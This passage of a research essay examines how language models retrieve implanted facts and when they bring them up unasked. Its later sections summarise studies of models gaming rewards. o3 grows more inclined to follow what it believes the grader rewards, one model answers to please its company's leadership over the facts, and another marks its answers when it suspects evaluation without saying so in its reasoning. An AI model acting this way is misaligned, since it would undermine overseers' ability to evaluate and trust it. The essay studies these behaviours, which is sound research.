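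A term between "encoded" and "known" is useful for the Orrin experiment. An encoded fact is retrievable from a cue if the model produces it when asked directly in the words of that cue. A fact is known, in Calderon and colleagues' sense, if it is retrievable from all four of their questions. Someone rewriting the backup ticket needs to know only whether the nine days are retrievable from the new phrase.

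The table shows the percentage of all facts in each group for some of the models. "Reasoning" means the model could write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Encoded but never known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
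| Gemma3-27b | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-4b | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma3-1b | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The larger Gemma3 models encoded far more facts than the smaller ones, but they also had more encoded facts that they couldn't recall. As models get larger, the number of facts they store seems to grow faster than the number they can recall.

Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after a single success but as unknown after a single failure. If knowing a fact required passing only the two forward questions, GPT-5 would have failed on about 17 percent of the facts it had encoded, compared with about 35 percent under the full definition.

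The rest of the difference comes from reversed questions. In the larger models, 40 to 50 percent of the unknown facts failed only in the reverse direction. Calderon and colleagues count such a fact as stored but inaccessible. But both of their encoding tasks run in the article's order, so they show only that the model has stored the forward link. If models store the two directions separately, as Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect, the reverse link may not be stored for some of these facts.

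Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. Their main evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among four options, reversed questions were easier than forward ones for 9 of the 13 models, and about as easy for the other four. But a model can choose the right option using only the forward link, as Lin and colleagues' fine-tuned models seem to have done, so the multiple-choice results don't show whether the reverse link exists.

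The evidence on rare facts doesn't depend on direction in the same way. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with those from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. But it could recall only 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones. Every frontier model tested showed the same pattern, which is hard to explain unless a model can store a fact well enough to complete the original text but still be unable to retrieve it reliably from a bare question.

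### What reasoning recovers

Models trained to reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20 percent of those they had not encoded. Each question asks for a single fact, so there is usually nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues therefore think reasoning mainly helps the model retrieve facts it has stored.

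Reasoning might merely make a model's answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by luck. In that case, the model would more often get at least one of its eight answers right, but not nearly all of them. The models trained to reason improved on both measures. Gemma3 models, which weren't trained to reason and did so only because the prompt told them to, got at least one answer right more often but nearly all of them right less often. For them, greater variety may be the better explanation.

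Reasoning can also supply cues that the question lacks. A model that starts writing about a band's early years produces text like the article in which it learned the fact. That text serves as a cue, like the category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment. For reversed questions, the model can also generate candidate answers and check each one in the forward direction. GPT-5 gained more from reasoning on reversed questions (19 points) than on forward ones (12 points), which is consistent with this kind of checking.

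To learn what a cue retrieves by itself, an experimenter should therefore have the model answer without reasoning first. But agents usually reason before they act, so a fact they can retrieve only by reasoning is still available to them. For the backup ticket, it would be worth asking the direct question both with and without reasoning.

### Why new phrasing made no difference to Wikipedia facts

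Calderon and colleagues compared the naturally worded questions with the near-verbatim ones, which should have been easier if rewording often made facts irretrievable. They ran 104 statistical tests, covering all 13 models with and without reasoning, both directions, and open and multiple-choice questions. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of them. This is the best evidence so far that capable models don't depend on the training wording when asked for a fact.

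The rewordings were mild, however. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The near-verbatim question mentions "three former members of Friends Again", and the natural one mentions "the three guys from Friends Again". Both questions keep the names of both bands and the words "bassist" and "formed". The Wikipedia passage contains 18 of the 22 words in the near-verbatim question and 14 of the 18 in the natural one. Shared bigrams fall further, from 9 of 21 to 4 of 17. By contrast, "How long are old files kept in Orrin's storage?" shares only 1 of its 9 words with the Orrin sentence.

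The correction for 104 tests was also strict, so the analysis could have missed a difference of a few points in a single model, though it would have detected a collapse like the one in Jang, Kim and Lee's experiment.

A more important reservation is that the models' training data probably also contained these Wikipedia facts in news stories, fan pages and copies of the articles, in many wordings and often in both directions. Such variety makes a fact easier to retrieve from new wordings, so we can't infer from a null result for these facts what happens when a model is trained on a fact in only one form, as with Jang, Kim and Lee's invented capitals.

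The rare Wikipedia facts may be an intermediate case. They have presumably appeared in fewer wordings than the popular ones, and models were worse at recalling them from questions. But they have also appeared fewer times overall, and page views are an imperfect measure of both. The 104 phrasing tests cover rare and popular facts together, so one could repeat them on the rare facts alone to separate the effect of varied wording from that of frequency.

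Where a fine-tuned fact falls on this scale depends on how varied the training documents are. A model trained on synthetic documents as varied as those used by Slocum and colleagues should answer a new question about the fact roughly as well as it answers questions about popular Wikipedia facts. There is less reason to expect this of a model fine-tuned on a few hundred copies of the Orrin sentence.

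### Right answers that a model never gives

The tests so far infer what a model has stored from prompts that succeed. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts in a model's internal states, including facts that the model never put into words. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question with a set of possible answers, the score is

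K = pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

The ranking can come from the probabilities the model gives the answers, which an outside observer can see. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state after a question and an answer and estimates whether the answer is right. If the probe ranks answers better than the probabilities do, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

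The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. The probe was trained on other questions so it couldn't simply learn the answers. On average, the probe's K was 40 percent higher than that of the best ranking based on probabilities, though the gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

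One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Four of the six answers they compared for Gemma were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

The other two answers were wrong, so there are eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probabilities rank three of these pairs correctly (K = 0.375), and the probe ranks all eight (K = 1). Gemma would nearly always have output BMW, although the probe could separate the right answers from the wrong ones using the model's internal state.

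For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list. For 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had never produced it. Under stricter conditions, including a probability below 1 percent for the right answer, the figure was 7.2 percent.

Some of these cases may be luck. The 9 percent is about a sixth of the questions with no correct sample, and a random ranking would put the right answer first a sixth of the time if each list had five wrong answers. But a model that doesn't know somebody's spouse probably produces many more than five names in 1,000 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the cases. When the probe chose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2 percent for the model's ordinary answers to 23.7 percent. It would have reached 32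 percent if the right answer had always been on the list.

A larger limitation for the question of wording is that Gekhman and colleagues asked about each fact in only one way. Their definition averages over all paraphrases of a question, but testing several would have taken too much computing. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples for one question might appear immediately for another. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models could retrieve much apparently hidden knowledge if given the right context. Still, the internal evidence shows that a model can have a record of an answer it fails to give in 1,000 attempts.

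### Supplying the first token of the answer

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it when they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a similar cue on 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model a factual question, started its reply with the first token of the correct answer, and let it continue. For English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Starting the reply with a random token instead made the answers worse.

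The models were most uncertain at this first token. For Llama-3.1 8B, supplying it corrected more errors than supplying further tokens of the answer then corrected. The 8B and 70B Llama models came close to recalling the fact in about two-fifths of their errors, where a correct start was among the model's probable tokens but it produced another.

An obvious objection is that the first token is a hint. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having known it. Tulving and Pearlstone's category names had the same problem, but a first token narrows down the answer much more than "weapons" narrows down "bomb".

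Sok and colleagues addressed the objection with what they call a crossed-cue control. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, and tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. Each token was thus right for one question and wrong for the other. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's probable tokens, and compared first tokens to which the model had assigned about equal probability. If the token were only a hint, the model should continue from "P" to Paris and from "L" to London with the same confidence, whichever answer was correct.

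| Model | Right start changed the answer | Wrong start changed the answer | More confident after the right start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models followed a wrong start at least as readily as a right one, so a changed answer is not evidence that a model knows the fact. But they continued more confidently from the right start in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected if the start were only a hint. A model would produce these figures if it recognised the right start in 20 to 33 percent of the questions and chose at random in the others. The objection is therefore partly correct. Some of the corrected errors involve stored facts, but in these difficult cases many are probably good guesses from a hint.

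Errors where the right first token was already among the model's candidates are more likely to be failures of recall. Sampled reasoning, which involves no hint, also suggests that some errors are failures of recall. When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, it reached the right answer at least once for 77 percent of the errors that supplying the first token had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62 and 47 percent. Sixteen attempts give more chances for a lucky answer, but luck alone doesn't explain why the two methods tend to correct the same errors.

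The models could recognise a right start to an answer, but this didn't enable them to find one. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 first characters and choose the continuation it was most confident in. A correct answer was among the candidates for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start. This resembles Nairne's account, in which the right item can be in memory and match the cue but not be retrieved because another item matches better.

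First-token cueing works poorly for the Orrin fact, because "nine" gives away the whole answer and "days" can follow any number. An experimenter can instead use the reworded cue in the question and compare the probability of "nine" in the copy of the model that learned "nine" with its probability in the copy that learned "ninety". If "nine" is clearly more probable in the first copy without being its top answer, the reworded cue does activate the stored fact, but too weakly to produce it as the answer. If the probability of "nine" is the same in both copies with the reworded cue but differs with the training wording, the fact is stored and the reworded cue doesn't retrieve it.

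## Salience: facts a model can recall but does not bring up unasked

Suppose the reworded cue passes the direct test because the agent answers "nine days" when asked how long Orrin's storage keeps old files. Given the backup ticket, the same agent may still schedule one backup a month, because nobody asked about deletion and it didn't bring up the nine-day limit. Some researchers who implant facts with synthetic documents have seen this problem often enough to look for remedies. Others find that their models readily use implanted facts without being asked about them.

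### Cue salience and fact salience

Cue salience is how prominent a cue is relative to the rest of the prompt. An agent will almost certainly notice the archive in a ticket titled "Backups for the Orrin archive", but it might miss it if the name appears only on line 60 of a configuration file, between a port number and a time zone. Moving the name from the title to line 60 lowers the cue salience but doesn't change the lexical match.

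Fact salience is how readily a model that can recall a fact brings it up unasked. Two agents could both read the ticket with Orrin in the title and answer a direct question about the archive, yet the nine days might come up for only one of them when it chooses an interval. The cue is equally prominent for both, so the difference must come from their training.

Models can leave a fact out of their reasoning even when it is written in the prompt and they don't have to retrieve it from their weights. In a side experiment, Højmark and colleagues added a few lines to short Python tasks, describing which coding style an automated grader rewarded and which style somebody else preferred. The models often ignored these lines and wrote the code. They discussed the preferences much more often when an instruction told them to consider each one explicitly. The prompts without that instruction also used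 older wording to describe the grader's preference, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

The position of the lines also mattered, but its effect varied by model. GPT-5.5 shifted clearly towards the grader's style when the lines were in the developer's message and only weakly when they were in the user's. Versions of OpenAI's o3 shifted more when the lines were in the user's message. These models learn to give developers' instructions more weight than users', so GPT-5.5 may have detected the lines equally well in both places but given them less weight in the user's message.

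### Salience is separate from belief and willingness

A model can bring up a fact that it doesn't consistently treat as true. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the cubic law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text about it.

Slocum and colleagues also told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on some false information, and asked what it might be. Some models named the subject of the implanted fact, and they did so about as often when the question described the information as true. If the models had been searching their memory for something doubtful, the word "false" should have made a difference. The researchers conclude that the subject came up because it was salient.

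Willingness is a separate matter again, because a model may recall a fact, accept it, and choose to act on something else. Højmark and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please OpenAI's leadership. They then fine-tuned it on two sets of documents about ways of building a list in Python. In one set, EU law required compact "comprehensions". In the other, OpenAI's leadership preferred explicit loops. When asked about the leadership's preference, the model was right 99 percent of the time. When asked about EU law, it gave these answers:

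| Answer about EU law | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 31% |
| Gave EU law the leadership's preference | 33% |
| Recalled both preferences, then answered to please the leadership | 18% |
| Described only the leadership's preference | 11% |
| Recalled both preferences, then chose the wrong style on its merits | 5% |

In the 18 percent, the model had plainly recalled what EU law required, so these answers show a lack of willingness. Højmark and colleagues also attribute the rest of the shortfall mainly to the model's loyalties. When they fine-tuned the same model on the EU documents alone, it answered every question about EU law correctly. This shows that the documents can teach the fact, but because it was a new training run, it doesn't show whether the first model had learned the fact properly. The competing documents could have garbled it, which would explain the 33 percent of answers that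 swapped the preferences.

### Perfect recall and almost no mention

Staff at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, described the salience problem most clearly in their 2026 notes on SDF. They had found that their models could state the implanted facts but ignored them in evaluation tasks. The notes give practical advice and contain few measurements of this gap, but a study by Højmark and colleagues, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides some.

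The study used documents about the preferences of four authorities: the automated grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Its main finding is that o3 became more inclined over the course of reinforcement learning to follow what it believed the grader rewarded. EU law was included for comparison because it should have little salience in a coding task. The EU law documents described fictional regulations, such as a "Digital Code Clarity Act", that have no natural connection with the model's situation.

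Each authority had 4,600 documents for each preference, with about 10.2 million tokens. The totals differed by fewer than 500 tokens, so none had an advantage in quantity. After fine-tuning on these documents, gpt-oss-120b without the loyalty training named EU law's preference 97 percent of the time and the grader's 95 percent.

The o3 versions also recalled the other authorities' preferences at high rates. But in their reasoning on four kinds of coding task, they almost never mentioned any authority except the grader. All the documents concerned the same few features of Python code, so a request to write Python should have been a reasonable cue for each authority's preference. The grader's preference probably came up more because o3 had been trained on coding tasks with graders. The documents about the grader may also have been closer in subject to programming than those about EU law. Højmark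 and colleagues raise this possibility but have not fully tested it.

Comparing versions of o3 from early and late in its reinforcement learning shows that fact salience can change while direct recall stays the same. The second row covers ten further coding tasks set in ethically awkward situations, such as a request to file a report on an airline's safety readings. It counts only the fifth of responses with the longest reasoning:

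| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the grader's preference when asked | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Mentions any preference from the documents while working | About 1% | About 11% |

Both versions had been fine-tuned on the same documents, and both could answer the direct question. The late version mentioned the facts about ten times as often, in responses of roughly similar length. A model may act on a fact without stating it, so these rates are a lower limit on how often the models recalled a fact.

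The early version's few mentions were also less accurate. In a task about checking financial records, 75 percent of them matched the training documents, compared with 95 percent of the late version's. In another task, the figures were 63 and 94 percent. A model that answers a direct question correctly can therefore misstate the same fact when mentioning it during other work.

The models also mentioned the documents' content much less often in the ten awkward situations than in short Python exercises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that complex environments generally make implanted facts less likely to come up. This may be because a longer task contains more material competing with the cue.

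A model's habit of thought can also provide a cue that the prompt lacks. In early experiments, the researchers gave the leadership-pleasing model only documents about EU law. The model already tended to think about what OpenAI's leadership wanted, and it did so even when writing ordinary Python functions. This led it to recall the EU regulation, conclude that the leadership would want to comply, and write comprehensions.

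### When a whole subject becomes more salient

Fine-tuning can make a subject more prominent regardless of what the documents claim about it. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this happened with honesty in their promise-breaking experiment. They fine-tuned the early version of o3 on documents stating either that the grader rewards finishing the task or that it rewards honesty, and each set also stated that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. The model broke its promise 40 percent of the time after training on the first set and 24 percent after training on the second, both well below its rate before fine-tuning.

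The researchers suggest that both sets made the model think more about honesty and promises. But each set also contained one authority that wanted honesty, and an early version with no strong preference between the two authorities might have followed whichever one wanted honesty. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it has no set of documents that discusses honesty without anyone demanding it.

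The same problem could arise with Orrin. Training on thousands of documents about lost files might make an agent more cautious about backups in general, even if it never recalled the nine days. Comparing it with an agent not trained on documents about Orrin would exaggerate how much it used the fact. The copy trained on "ninety days" is a better comparison, because its documents would mention lost files just as often.

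Such a bias towards a subject can be visible inside a model even when it reads something unrelated. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues compared the internal states of models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. For each of the first five tokens of a text, they calculated

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

where h is the list of numbers representing the model's state halfway through its layers. They averaged δ over 10,000 samples of ordinary text. If fine-tuning had changed the model only where its subject came up, this average should have contained little about the subject.

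They examined 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them made with SDF, and the average usually revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a small model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the average translated into words such as "culinary". When they added a multiple of it to the model's states while the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply turned into something like a cake recipe. The addition was artificial, but its direction came entirely from text unrelated to cakes.

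The trace seems to contain the subject more than the particular fact. An AI agent used these methods to guess what the cake model had been trained on. It answered technical cookery and recipes, which scored 3 out of 5. Minder and colleagues think the bias comes from training documents that all share one theme, since a model can predict them better if it always expects that theme. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the bias, but sometimes the model then learned the intended content less well.

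### Four ways to make a fact come up

Apollo Research tried four changes to the usual SDF procedure. Each makes the training text more like the prompts where the fact was meant to come up, or weakens whatever keeps the model from mentioning it.

They dropped the short marker that Slocum and colleagues put in front of every synthetic document. When the marker is used, the model is trained to predict only the document that follows, not the marker itself. It therefore learns to treat the marker as a trigger for bringing up the fact, and ordinary prompts don't contain the marker. Because the marker has no meaning, this effect comes from lexical match alone. Without the marker, the model can only connect the fact with the documents' own words and subjects.

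In some experiments they also left out the ordinary web pages, which teach the model that most text is unrelated to the implanted fact. Leaving these pages out should strengthen the kind of bias that Minder and colleagues found, which doesn't depend on a cue.

Without these two precautions, Slocum and colleagues' models brought up the fact too readily. One of their false facts was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and won unanimous approval. A model asked about careers in healthcare policy might cite Relyvrio as an example. The researchers also wrote requests that were unrelated to the fact but contained words likely to trigger it. One was for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, with scenes involving committees and votes, and the reply could feature a character reading Relyvrio's trial results. This suggests that a few shared words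 can lead a model to mention a fact that has no bearing on the request, at least if the model is already inclined to mention it.

Slocum and colleagues found another accidental cue in the synthetic documents, which contain words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, models often named the implanted fact. The researchers think the documents' vocabulary is the likely reason, but they didn't test this directly by retraining the models on documents without those words.

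The third change was to write documents about situations closer to the test. In one example from the Apollo Research notes, the model has to reorganise server code written in TypeScript, a programming language. A document about what EU rules require "when refactoring TypeScript services" might affect the model's work even if a general document about EU regulators preferring cautious error handling did not. In some experiments, such changes made the models recall the facts much more often during the task.

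The notes describe these documents as semantically closer to the test, but the documents also share more words with it and state a different fact. The general document leaves the model to work out that the regulators' preference applies to TypeScript, while the specific one states it. The equivalent for Orrin would be a handbook page telling customers to run backups more often than every nine days. An agent trained on that page might do better because it recognised the word "backup", or because it no longer had to work out why deletion matters. According to the notes, the problem may mostly affect smaller models, since larger ones tend to represent a concept in similar ways however it is worded.

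In the fourth change, the researchers made the lexical match as close as possible by putting the actual test prompts in front of the training documents, so that the model learned to continue each prompt with text about the fact. This was the most effective method for recall, but it suited only some models. Others started to write like web documents and became much worse as chat assistants, so the researchers largely gave it up. It would also be a poor test of whether a fact comes up naturally, because the model was trained to follow that prompt with that fact.

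All this comes from practical experience, and the notes include no controlled comparisons of the four changes. Højmark and colleagues used the first two in their main experiments and still found low rates of recall in some environments. But the pattern is what one would expect if a model brings up a fact more often when the task resembles the text it learned the fact from.

A rough calculation shows how the changes might work together. Suppose that the log-odds of a fact coming up are the sum of two numbers:

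log-odds = b + m

Here b is the model's general readiness to bring up the fact, and m is what the cue contributes. Dropping the web pages would raise b, and writing documents closer to the task would raise m. If rewording a cue lowers m from 4 to 2, the effect depends on b:

| General readiness | Original cue | Reworded cue |
|---|---|---|
| b = −4 | 50% | 12% |
| b = 0 | 98% | 88% |

The same rewording causes a drop of 38 percentage points in one model and 10 in the other. These numbers are invented, and real cues may not combine so simply. But if an experimenter makes a fact very salient to ensure that the model uses it, changing the wording may have little effect.

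### Facts used in unfamiliar tasks

Slocum and colleagues report more optimistic results. They tested 24 implanted facts, each in its own copy of Llama 3.3 70B, and kept the marker and the web pages, which should have made the facts less salient. The models still used most of the facts in tasks with tools and detailed requirements, although these tasks looked quite unlike the news articles and textbooks in the training data.

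Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the low end, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description of the fact. More variety made little difference to how well models answered direct questions, but it greatly improved their performance when they had to apply the fact more widely.

So direct questions would not have shown which models could use the fact. Slocum and colleagues think varied documents force a model to connect the fact with more of what it already knows. Varied documents are also more likely to include one that resembles the test, as in Apollo Research's third change. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The wider tests also require more reasoning, as well as more salience.

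Variety here means different kinds of document, not a large number of them. Apollo Research kept training at about 20.5 million tokens and compared unique documents with repeated passes over fewer documents. In several experiments, three passes produced the best recall and the largest change in behaviour. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that using far fewer documents, with more passes, did not weaken belief in the more plausible facts.

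The vocabulary of the documents had a smaller effect. When Slocum and colleagues replaced technical language with everyday language, the model's belief in the facts fell on some tests. The drop was clearest when the model read full descriptions of the true and false versions and judged which was more likely. Those descriptions were highly technical, so the rewritten documents shared less vocabulary with them. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, and Slocum and colleagues can't say which change caused the drop. Replacing or removing the experts and institutions named in the documents made no difference.

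The models' answers to direct questions hardly depended on the wording. The models had learned the facts from English documents, but their answers matched the implanted facts as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. This doesn't show whether a fact would come up unasked in a backup ticket written in Korean.

Sutradhar and Roger used a tag in almost the opposite way to Slocum and colleagues, by putting the fact itself inside it. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document following a tag that stated its fact. Then they put new facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. They counted how often the model acted on a fact without naming the prompt as its source:

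| Training facts | Acted on a new fact without naming the source |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

These facts were in the tag, so the model didn't have to retrieve them from its weights. It had learned to treat anything in the tag as its own knowledge. The starting figure was low mostly because the original model tended to name its source, so the rise doesn't measure salience alone. To keep the model from overusing the tag, Sutradhar and Roger also trained it to leave out irrelevant facts in the tag when answering ordinary requests. Training can thus teach a model both a fact and when to bring it up.

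### Why the results differ

Differences in training procedure make the disagreement harder to explain. Apollo Research removed the marker and the web pages and still had trouble getting facts to come up, while Slocum and colleagues kept both and reported widespread use of the facts. Differences in the models and in the variety of the documents may explain part of the contrast, but differences in the tasks and scoring probably explain more.

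Some of Slocum and colleagues' tasks came close to describing the implanted fact. One false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. In the test, the model had to improve a trading program, and the prompt mentioned that traders seem to "cluster orders around certain percentage-based retracement levels". The description used to generate the training documents has the phrase "orders clustering around Fibonacci retracement levels", which contains four of the seven words in the prompt's phrase. The model proposed a method based on Fibonacci levels and cited the invented research behind it. The task's format was new to the model, but the cue was prominent and closely matched the fact in both words and meaning.

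Other tasks required an answer that the fact supplies. A cake recipe needs an oven temperature, so a user who requests one is in effect asking directly for the temperature. A model can write a good Python function without drawing on what EU law prefers, so whether it brings up that fact depends much more on the fact's salience.

The scoring also differed. Slocum and colleagues had another model judge whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one better, and they skipped responses that were too ambiguous to judge. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 45 follow the false fact, 5 follow the true one, and 50 mention neither. Leaving out those 50 gives a score of 90 percent, although the false fact came up in fewer than half of the responses. They don't say how many responses they skipped in these tasks, so the effect may have been small. A score of this kind mostly measures which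 version a model relies on once the subject has come up, whereas Højmark and colleagues' rates of mention include responses in which it never comes up.

The backup ticket is more like the Python function than the cake recipe. It requires an interval, and an agent can choose a sensible-looking one without considering how long Orrin keeps anything. If the ticket also required the date on which the archive would delete each copy, the agent would have to consider the deletion rule, and it would probably recall the nine days even if that fact had little salience.

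## Does rewording change salience or retrieval?

Suppose an experimenter runs the backup task many times with each version of the ticket. With "the Orrin archive and its records", the agent uses the nine-day limit in 60 percent of runs. With "Orrin's storage for old files", it does so in 20 percent. These figures are invented, as are all the others for Orrin in this section. A tempting argument runs as follows:

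1. The agent uses the fact more often when the cue has the training wording than when it has the new wording.
2. Both cues concern the same fact.
3. If the agent can retrieve a fact from one cue, it can retrieve it from any other cue that concerns the same fact.
4. The new wording therefore changed only how salient the fact was.

People rarely state the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

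### Testing the premises

Some experimental evidence supports the first premise, at least for learned behaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on advice that suits one setting, such as keeping research data so that others can check the results. They then asked the models about settings where the same advice is harmful, such as how an app should handle its users' personal data. On these privacy questions, the share of harmful answers rose from at most 2.4 percent before fine-tuning to between 12 and 31 percent afterwards.

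They also had another model reword the privacy questions without changing what the questions asked for. Changing as many words as possible made harmful answers less common in all four models, but they were still much more common than in the original models. Avoiding 20 particularly influential words had a similar or slightly larger effect. Keeping those words and changing the rest generally brought the rate of harmful answers back towards its level for the original questions.

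The researchers looked for the influential words by hiding each word in turn and measuring how much the probability of typical learned answers changed. An experimenter could do the same with the Orrin cue by recording how far the probability of "nine" falls when each word is hidden. But the rate of harmful answers measures only use, so these results don't show why the rewording reduced that rate.

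A gap in use is evidence about wording only if nothing else changed. A rewording can accidentally reverse the direction or drop a name, and each of these has a large effect of its own. It can also change the prompt's format or make the prompt look more like a test.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show how much the format can matter. They trained a model on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models, the X100 series, that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe somebody is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to do this without discussing it in its reasoning. The researchers then told the model that it was an X100. In one condition they added that the conversation was an evaluation. The table shows how often the sign appeared:

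| Test material | Not told about an evaluation | Told it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Harmful tasks with tools (AgentHarm) | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Office scenarios with tools (Agentic Misalignment) | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The added statement was the same throughout the right-hand column, so its wording can't explain the differences. The model could also describe the rule when asked. Donnelly and colleagues think it failed in the tool tasks because the second stage of training used prompts in the style of exams and other benchmarks. If rewriting a ticket also changes it from a chat message into a configuration file, the new format alone could make the agent stop using the nine days.

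The left-hand column shows the effect of a question looking like a test. Without being told anything, the model marked nearly all its answers to exam questions and few of the others. An agent might also take a terse paraphrase such as "Storage: Orrin. Interval: ___" for a test item, and might then choose its interval differently for reasons unrelated to memory.

Judged by filling in the answer, the second premise holds for the two Orrin cues. But that method tests what the cues mean to a reader, and a model may group prompts by their form. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, given under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the copies rarely or never called themselves Hitler when tested with no instruction, but they often did with the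 opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The test questions kept a distinctive answer format from the training data, so the instruction wasn't the only cue.

Results also varied between copies that differed only in their random training seed. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never called themselves Hitler and others did so in 90 percent of replies. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar variation for a model trained to link harmful behaviour to an invented token. English synonyms for the token, and even a negated version of the training prompt, often still triggered the behaviour, but how strongly depended on the seed. An experimenter should therefore fine-tune several copies of the Orrin agent with different seeds before attributing a difference to the wording.

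The third premise is false as a general rule, because Jang, Kim and Lee's small model failed on every list entry. It may often be true of larger models with varied training text, since Calderon and colleagues found that rewording direct questions about Wikipedia facts had no significant effect. An experiment would be needed to tell whether it is true of this agent and this phrase.

### A product of three probabilities

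To use the trained fact, the agent has to register the cue, retrieve the nine days, and apply them to the choice of interval. If it never uses the fact in any other way, then

P(use) = P(registered) × P(retrieved | registered) × P(applied | retrieved)

Cue salience mainly affects the first factor. A direct question gives an estimate of the second. Suppose that the agent answers "nine days" to 95 percent of direct questions in the training wording. The other two factors then multiply to 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63. If the paraphrase affects only retrieval, this 0.63 stays the same, and the predicted rate of use is 0.63 times the rate of direct recall from the paraphrase:

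| Direct recall from the paraphrase | Use predicted from lost retrieval alone | Observed use | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 20% | Nothing |
| 60% | 38% | 20% | A further fall by nearly half |
| 90% | 57% | 20% | A further fall by nearly two-thirds |

Lost retrieval is enough to explain the whole result in the top row, but it explains almost none of the result in the bottom row. There, the agent must have noticed the cue less often, failed to bring up a fact it could retrieve, or failed to apply that fact.

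The most doubtful assumption is that a direct question measures what the same phrase would retrieve during the task. A direct question is a stronger cue than a passing mention because it explicitly asks for a length of time and contains no port numbers or file paths to compete with the archive's name.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, measured a similar difference in AI agents that keep facts about their users in an external memory. They tested each of 1,000 user preferences with a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and a matching task, such as planning a spring picnic when the request doesn't mention allergies. With a memory system called Mem0, the agent answered the question correctly but ignored the preference in the task in 722 cases.

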